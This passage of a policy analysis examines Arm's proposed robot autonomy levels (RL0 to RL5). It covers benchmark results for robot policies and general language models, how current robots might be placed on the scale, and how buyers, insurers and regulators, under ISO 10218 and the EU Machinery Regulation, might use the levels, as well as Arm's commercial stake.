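Test conditions are also difficult to hold steady. *RoboArena* (2025) lists the obstacles to comparing robots across many real places, including reproducing the layout and lighting and allowing for manufacturing differences between the robots. RoboDojo deals with this by fixing the positions of the arms, cameras and lamps in a standard frame. Before each trial, an evaluator lays a transparent picture of the correct layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until they match. Three people then score each recorded trial under a double-blind protocol.

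That makes the comparison between policies fair, but a standard frame is very different from a busy factory. A useful test report would therefore include trials under fixed conditions to compare robots and trials under the buyer's own conditions to predict failures. Buyers can run some of these trials themselves. According to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, the public benefit corporation Robocurve tests AI models and robots on real tasks and gives away its testing software.

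### Robot benchmarks in late 2026

In the RoboDojo results that Chen and colleagues froze on 3 July 2026, the best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials on 18 real tasks, such as hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. People who controlled the same arms by hand succeeded every time, so the hardware was good enough. In simulation, the best policy averaged 8.8% and human operators averaged 76%. RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, which require familiar skills to reach an unfamiliar goal, are its closest equivalent to a test for RL4. No policy succeeded in even 2% of them.

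General-purpose language models brought much higher scores within months. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly ranked above models built for robots to lead RoboDojo. 徐 and colleagues report in a DoNews column that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 64.9% on the simulated tasks by late November, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. The settings may not match those of the July ranking exactly, but that difference can't explain a rise from under 10% to nearly 65%.

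Real robots also improved, from a lower base. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks for two-armed robots. XDOF runs each task 30 times on six identical workstations and can finish all 480 trials in a day, while people record dropped objects and collisions. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before.

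The T-shirt task shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. The 3/n rule also works for successes, so their combined success rate was probably below about 2%. That conclusion was sound for those models but didn't help predict how the next one would perform.

The models' skills are still very uneven. On Artificial Analysis' ten simulated tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore pass a level that required a 50% success rate overall, but not one that required 50% on every task,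 because it failed at the laundry.

Two of the same models scored zero on physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam. Its jobs include making milk tea and coffee and working at a checkout, according to 新浪科技. The length of such jobs may explain much of the difference. A robot that succeeded at each step 41% of the time would finish a ten-step job about once in 7,000 attempts.

### The Robot Intelligence Index

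Playground combines results from several benchmarks into one rating, the Robot Intelligence Index, which works much like a chess rating. A policy gains points by outscoring others on the same benchmark, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The model π0 led in October 2024 with about 1,250 points. On 23 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 2,051. The gap of about 800 points means odds of

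10^(800/400) = 100 to 1

that GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0 on a given benchmark. For two years, the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks.

General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed to control robots. Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies are less than three months old. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

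By that measure, more than half the tasks are still unsolved. The best model finishes one in 10 of the hardest tasks on real robots, at 30 minutes and $115 per success. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in 10 within a year, in about 3 minutes and for about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection relies on three months of data, and much of the gain in those months came from two models released eight days apart.

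The rating is relative, so it can't show whether a robot is good enough for a job. If one policy succeeded in 12% of attempts on every benchmark and another in 10%, the first would win every comparison and could end up hundreds of points ahead, although both would be useless in a factory. A level needs a fixed pass mark. Playground also invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it has a commercial interest in people following the index. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but RoboDojo has a better arrangement for deciding levels, because a nonprofit and universities run its official tests without company funding.

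Speed is the main thing the headline scores leave out. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time before it moves. 徐 and colleagues put Claude Fable 5.2's planning at one or two decisions a second, while fingers need 20 to 100 corrections a second to hold a slipping object. In an independent test on a real arm, a language model playing checkers dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times.

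### Where today's robots stand

Arm has published no tests, so anyone assigning levels to current robots has to infer them from what the robots do at work. Epoch AI's February 2026 survey is the broadest source, though it predates the recent gains in laboratories.

| Robots | Plausible level | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed factory arms | RL0 | High |
| Warehouse picking and transport robots | RL2 | Moderate |
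| Humanoids in paid work | RL0 to RL2 | Low |
| Laboratory robots run by large models | RL4 for interpreting instructions, but perhaps below RL2 for reacting to changes | Low |

Most industrial robots follow a script. Epoch AI's example is a Fanuc arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another, and it can be placed at RL0 without a benchmark. The Chinese battery maker CATL, by contrast, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The cables twist and sag, so the robots presumably correct their movements as they go, which would suggest RL2 for that one task.

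In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm stows and picks items ranging from books to bags of candy, adjusts its grip to each and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan works in an area closed to people, so its work there can't demonstrate RL3 behavior. Aethon's T3 delivery robots do meet people as they travel through multi-floor hospitals, but steering around someone requires only RL2. Epoch AI gives no evidence that the robots respond differently to a nurse and a confused patient. They may well do so, but nobody seems to have tested it.

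Humanoids are harder to place on the scale because the same body can run very different software. In an hour of package sorting, Figure's humanoid handled cardboard boxes roughly and plastic packages gently, and recovered from small mistakes. This is consistent with RL2, but one such test is not enough to rate humanoids as a class. Fraunhofer IPA gave the Unitree G1 a low rating as delivered, which suggests that many other humanoids would rate near the bottom until their owners add software.

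Laboratory systems have the most uneven results. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though often not on the first try, and GPT-6.2 Astra can work out a chess move or a sum and then carry it out with a robot's hands. Both look like RL4 abilities. But Zeyu Shen, a researcher at Princeton, told Williams that GPT-6 Astra doesn't react well enough to sudden changes in its surroundings, which RL2 requires. Such a system might get no further than RL1 if a robot must pass every lower level first, but it is RL4 if its best ability counts. Its label therefore depends more on the missing rule for combining abilities than on any measurement. Several laboratory systems also meet the loose reading of RL5, as the earlier comparison of self-improving robots showed.

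Confidence about humanoids and laboratory robots is low because it is unclear both what they can do and which behavior each level requires. More trials would reduce the uncertainty about the robots' abilities, but only Arm can settle what the levels require.

### Would the top levels fill up?

Until recently, a robot maker needed years of research to give a machine anything like RL4 behavior, but now it can connect an existing robot arm to a general language model over the internet. Figure has linked its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots keep track of their tasks. If RL4 requires only that a robot can turn a vague order into sensible actions some of the time, hundreds of products could qualify soon after a good model comes out. A robot that saves notes from one job to the next might then meet a loose definition of RL5.

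A level is less useful for telling robots apart when many robots share it. If robots were spread evenly over the six levels, two chosen at random would have different levels 83% of the time. If 80% of them were RL4 and the rest were spread evenly over the other five levels, that would fall to 35%, so a buyer comparing two robots would usually see the same level on both.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it, and XDOF expects models to reach the top score on Ember-0 soon, although the best one still fails more than half the time. Benchmark developers can replace a test with a harder one. Arm can't do this as easily, because making RL4 harder to reach would downgrade robots that customers have already bought.

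Working robots probably won't crowd the top levels for some time. Factories have millions of arms that follow fixed rules, and their owners have little reason to replace a machine that does its job. RL0 would therefore be the most crowded level among installed robots. Claims of the top levels would accumulate first in sales brochures and research papers, where a single success may be enough for a claim.

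A pass mark would slow this down. If RL4 required 90% success on unfamiliar orders, with new orders for every test, the results from Ember-0 and Artificial Analysis suggest that few if any general-purpose systems would qualify in late 2026. At the pace of the last three months, that could change within a year or two. Keeping each level's definition as it is and printing the test result next to it would work for longer. A label such as "RL4, 285 of 300 unfamiliar orders completed, median time 40 seconds, in a closed aisle" would still distinguish robots when every robot on the market is RL4.

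## Adoption by buyers, insurers and regulators, and Arm's own interest

In GamesBeat's text, Grisenthwaite describes the framework as a layer between broad market claims and detailed engineering choices, and says it could help customers, integrators, insurers and regulators. These groups make different decisions, and knowing a robot's level would help with some decisions more than others.

### What a level would tell each user

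A buyer's specification tells suppliers what the robot must do. Arm says common requirements would simplify supplier qualification, in which a buyer decides which companies can supply it. The factory with the drilling job could ask for "RL2 or higher" and expect robot arms that cope with a moved bin. But without an agreed test, the factory would struggle to enforce that requirement. The requirement would also exclude an RL0 arm with a good parts feeder, which might do the job for less.

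*What Makes a Robot Truly Autonomous?* (Singh, 2026) describes an academic framework that addresses part of this problem by giving each robot a level and a degree. The level shows whether the robot has the capabilities a task demands, and the degree shows how well it performs them. Owners can also track the measurements during operation to notice when a robot's performance starts to decline. The factory could use an RL level in a similar way, but it would still have to write the performance requirement itself, such as handling 99% of loads without help and taking no more than 8 seconds per load.

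For an integrator, the level suggests how tightly to control the robot's surroundings. An RL0 arm may need a feeder that presents every part the same way round, while an RL2 arm may manage with an ordinary bin. If the feeder costs $30,000 and the RL2 arm costs $20,000 more than the RL0 arm, choosing the RL2 arm saves $10,000. In a press release in Pipeline, STRADVISION describes a narrower use, in which shared terms would let engineers specify what a machine must perceive, whatever chips and software it uses. They would need the perception entry in the capability profile for this, not the headline level.

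Armstrong of Cyber Risk Insights says on Arm's page that consistent language would help insurers assess exposure, or how much they could lose. An insurer estimates this from how often accidents happen and what they cost. If a delivery robot injures someone once in every 100,000 hours it spends near people, and the average claim costs $50,000, the expected cost is $5 a year in a warehouse where people are near it for 10 hours a year. For the same robot, at the same level, the expected cost is $1,500 a year in a busy shop where people are near it for 3,000 hours.

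Levels could still help insurers organize their records. If insurers noted the robot's level on every claim, they might eventually learn whether RL4 robots cause more losses than RL2 robots. But an insurer would need to cover about 2,300 robots at each level for a year to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of one claim per 100 robots a year from a rate of two. The robots' makers would also all have to assign levels the same way.

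RL5 may matter more to insurers than the other levels, because robots that share what they learn can fail together. Suppose 200 robots each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the insurer can expect about two claims a year. If all 200 robots receive the same updates, and there is a 1% chance that a year's updates contain the fault, the average is still two, but the claims would arrive 200 at a time, about once a century. An attacker who got into the update system could cause the same kind of loss. An insurer would therefore want to know who approves updates, which an RL5 rating doesn't specify.

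Regulators need terms they can use in rules. Lirio of Dekra says in GamesBeat's text that without a common reference point, every jurisdiction will keep inventing its own taxonomy, and manufacturers will have to translate between them. He adds that robots can't be compared by technical specifications alone, because their value and safety depend on the task, the risks and the environment. His argument supports a shared vocabulary, but it also counts against relying on a level, because a level doesn't account for the task, the risks or the environment.

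Lirio's remedy is independent testing and certification. Dekra sells these services and would gain if they were required. His point is still a good one, because companies can easily avoid a legal duty that depends on a label they choose themselves, as Tesla showed in California by choosing Level 2.

Instead of Arm's levels, lawmakers could also use one of the Foundation for American Innovation's three ways to define what a law covers: robots running highly autonomous software, robots capable of running it, or the software itself. A law on capable robots might cover a robot like Unitree's G1 from the day of sale, while a law on robots running the software might cover it only after the owner installs that software.

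### Why a level doesn't measure risk

Risk combines how likely an injury is with how bad it would be. How bad it would be depends partly on the energy of the moving machine:

energy = ½ × mass × speed².

An RL0 welding arm with 200 kilograms of moving parts swinging at 2 meters per second has ½ × 200 × 2² = 400 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 20-kilogram weight that has fallen 2 meters. A 10-kilogram RL4 helper moving at 0.25 meters per second has at most ½ × 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.3 joules. The simpler robot can hit someone with roughly 1,300 times as much energy.

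The risk of injury depends on more than energy. A slow arm can crush a hand against a wall, and a light one holding a blade can cut someone. The likelihood of injury also depends on where people stand and what protects them. In the examples below, the risk changes while the level stays the same.

| Robot and setting | Level | Likelihood of contact | Possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy welding arm behind a locked fence | RL0 | Very low | Severe |
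| Same arm, running with the gate open | RL0 | High | Severe |
| Light arm that hands a worker soft packages | RL4 | High, by design | Usually minor |
| Same arm, handing over knives | RL4 | High, by design | Severe |

Greater sophistication can make an accident more or less likely. A robot that recognizes a cleaner may keep out of the cleaner's way, while one that interprets vague orders may move unexpectedly. A safety reviewer could reasonably treat a high level as a reason to ask more questions, but not as an estimate of danger.

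### How safety standards sort robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition and introduced two classes based on physical limits. Class I robots have a mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag) and a speed of up to 250 millimeters per second, according to Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric. Anything above these limits is Class II, which includes most industrial robots, according to the equipment maker IDEC.

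The class depends on the arm's maximum capability, so a maker can't get a powerful arm into Class I by programming it to move gently. The American standards organization ANSI says the standard also includes a method for measuring the maximum force. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the safety controls on Class I robots usually have to reach only performance level b. That level allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, while level d allows at most one. The slow RL4 helper could therefore face lighter requirements than the RL0 welding arm if its grip is weak enough.

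The standard also separates the robot from its use. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, as iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* explains, and leaves the hazards of uses such as welding or laser cutting to Part 2. The integrator has to deal with those hazards on site, so a level that a maker assigns in its own factory can't account for them.

Part 2 now also covers collaborative work, which used to have its own document. Grisenthwaite complains that "collaborative" has no consistent meaning, but IBF Solutions lists three defined types: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot slows down or stops as people approach, or the robot limits its force so that contact does no harm. A data sheet that specified one of these types would help a buyer more than one that gave an RL level.

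On 7 September 2026, the day before Arm announced its framework, the EU listed both parts of the 2025 edition in its Official Journal, according to IBF Solutions. A machine that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But the listing was under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation will replace on 20 January 2027, and the European Commission lists standards for the new regulation separately.

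Humanoids fit these standards poorly. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, reports that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. ISO is therefore drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Work began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and in June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a European version is also in draft.

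The draft applies to robots that could become unstable without power, however sophisticated they are. If a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its center of gravity drops 0.8 meters, it releases about 470 joules, more than the swinging welding arm. It releases the same energy whether it runs a fixed routine or can interpret an order.

Where a robot works and how it is supervised also determine which standard applies. The draft would cover a G1 that finds its own way around a warehouse closed to the public. It would not cover the same robot if an operator steered all its movements by remote control, or if it worked in a shopping center. For the shopping center, its maker would have to look to another standard, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. A new edition of ISO 13482 was in its approval phase in June 2026.

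### The EU's rules for machines that learn

The EU's new Machinery Regulation comes closer than any other law to using one of Arm's levels. It requires an independent body to assess six categories of high-risk products, including vehicle lifts and some cartridge-powered tools. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, two other categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

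That sounds like RL5, but the category only covers learning that performs a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A light curtain performs one, and a routine for gripping oily parts normally doesn't. The two schemes can therefore sort the same arm very differently:

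| Drilling arm | Plain reading of Arm's level | Independent assessment because of machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Learns better grips at work, behind a fixed light curtain | RL5 | No |
| Follows fixed rules, but stops when a camera system that keeps learning detects a person | RL0, apart from the camera system | Yes |
| Same, but the camera system stopped learning before delivery | RL0 | Unclear |

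The last case depends on what "self-evolving" means. In ordinary English, a model that no longer changes isn't evolving. But the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that training is a form of evolution, so most machine-learning components with a safety role would probably need the stricter assessment. This is one firm's interpretation and may be too broad, but a manufacturer has reason to take it seriously because it could have to withdraw a product if it wrongly ignored this reading.

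The Commission can add categories to the list or remove them. It has to consider the probability and severity of harm, including how many people a machine could affect, how long they are exposed and whether they could avoid the injury. It also has to consider at least four years of accident data. Sophistication isn't a criterion, but a product with serious potential risk can end up in the strictest group if no suitable standards exist or if experts are unsure how to assess a new technology. A more sophisticated robot might therefore face stricter rules if its technology is new.

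The regulation also treats a change after delivery as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it increases the danger enough to require new protection. Whether a robot that learns at work meets this definition depends largely on what its maker planned. If the maker designed the drilling cell for speeds of up to 1 meter per second, an arm that learns to move at 0.9 stays within the plan. The maker of an RL5 robot therefore has good reason to write down the limits of its learning in advance, and a customer would learn more from those limits than from the RL5 rating.

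A July 2026 amendment to EU law kept some machines that use AI from coming under the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements can cover AI that acts as a safety component and AI-based machines in their own right.

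Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the change because AI increasingly does jobs that mechanical guards used to do. EUROGIP says that lawmakers meant to reorganize the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. During the remaining 20 months or so, officials need clear terms for what AI in machines does. Arm's vocabulary could help them if its definitions were stable and anyone could test them.

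### What Arm stands to gain

Arm makes money through license fees and royalties, as SiliconANGLE's *Chip designer Arm targets robotics with new Physical AI business* (2026) explains. Arm set up its physical AI unit in January 2026 as part of an effort to increase revenue. Henry's announcement of the framework describes physical AI as a $200 billion annual opportunity for computing in the 2030s, a figure its footnote attributes to Arm's own estimates.

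Arm puts today's market at about $25 billion a year, according to Electronic Specifier's *Is AI leaving the data centre?*. To reach $200 billion by 2035, it would have to grow by about 26% a year. For example, a 2% royalty on half of a $200 billion market would bring in $2 billion a year, though Arm hasn't published such a forecast. Even a small share of the market would justify the cost of writing a manifesto.

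Electronic Specifier sees the framework as part of a strategy Arm has already used in phones and, more recently, cloud servers. Arm enters a market early and helps define the industry's shared language and building blocks, so that its chips are the default choice when the market matures.

Shared terms could have this effect through the hardware requirements that Henry wants to attach to the levels. If a guide to RL3 recommended a power limit and an amount of memory that happened to match Arm's latest robot platform, a company using another processor might build a robot that behaves just as well and still have to explain to every customer why it doesn't follow the guide. A scale that leads up to self-improving machines may also encourage buyers to pay for more computing than a job requires. Grisenthwaite has pointed out that a higher level isn't always better, but salespeople have little reason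 to tell buyers that.

Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told 李 that competing robot scales are partly a contest over who defines the industry's future. He thinks whoever leads the drafting of a scale has a chance to make its own technical approach an option for everyone. He was explaining why so many organizations promote their own scales, so the suspicion of self-interest also applies to AgiBot and the Beijing center.

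Harold is less sure that the effort will succeed. He expects Arm to have trouble persuading the rest of the industry to use its taxonomy and can't see why Arm thinks it's worth trying. He suggests that Arm may stick to it so firmly that its partners have to adopt it. He advises robot makers that use other technologies not to let Arm control how the subject is discussed.

Arm may benefit from the scale even if the levels don't favor its products, because many of the companies that sell robot computers already use Arm's designs. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, for example, is built on Arm's Neoverse technology, according to Arm. If clearer language helps the whole market grow, Arm earns more. Companies that base their processors on other designs, such as Intel, AMD and developers of chips that use the open RISC-V design, have the most reason to worry.

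### Arm's reply

At the launch, Arm said the framework was architecture-agnostic and open to other contributors, and O'Driscoll said it wasn't meant to compete with existing standards. Arm can cite these statements against the charge of self-interest. Grisenthwaite also argues that Arm is well placed to lead because it doesn't build finished robots.

That last argument is only partly convincing, because Arm has no robot of its own to favor but does have processors. One test of whether the scale is architecture-agnostic is to replace a robot's Arm processor with another kind. If the robot behaves as before, it should keep its level. It would if the levels refer only to behavior, but it might not if memory or compute placement became part of the definitions.

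Anyone can send feedback on the scale through the form on Arm's website, but Arm hosts the documentation, and neither Grisenthwaite nor Henry explains who decides when contributors disagree. This is normal for a three-month-old proposal, but it would be a serious weakness if insurers or governments relied on the scale.

### From proposal to standard

There is little sign that anyone uses the levels yet. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no product sold with an RL level, no tender that requires one and no standards committee that has taken up the framework. The press often doesn't report on tenders and committee papers, so it may have missed some early use. The closest thing to adoption is STRADVISION's stated wish to define perception in shared terms. NHTSA also took two years to adopt the SAE levels after they were first published.

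To become a standard, the framework would need an owner that doesn't sell processors. Arm could offer it to IEEE or to ISO's robotics committee, which is responsible for the draft on balancing robots. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the ISO work, describes multi-day meetings where manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the wording in detail. Smaller groups resolve open questions between meetings. Under this process, no company can settle a definition alone, and a company that objects has to explain its reasons to competitors.

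The drawback is that standards bodies work slowly. Fourteen years passed between the last two editions of ISO 10218, while the best robot models now change within months. A standards body could keep the level definitions stable and put the tests in a separate document that it updates every year. It would also have to publish its drafts, the comments on them and the reasons for each change, so that a robot maker could see why its machine had moved from RL3 to RL2.

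The tests would need a pass mark and laboratories with no stake in the result, as Lirio wants. Chinese organizations already have their own scales for humanoids, so an international version would also need an explanation of how it relates to them. The Beijing center told 李 that it welcomes Arm to the discussion, and that a widely accepted standard needs companies, universities, research institutes and users to take part.

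Rival chipmakers would be the hardest to recruit, and none of the framework's named supporters is a major competitor to Arm in processor design. A joint trial might persuade some rivals. An independent laboratory could run the same robot and policy on an Arm processor and on an Intel one, and have evaluators assign a level without knowing which processor the robot was using.
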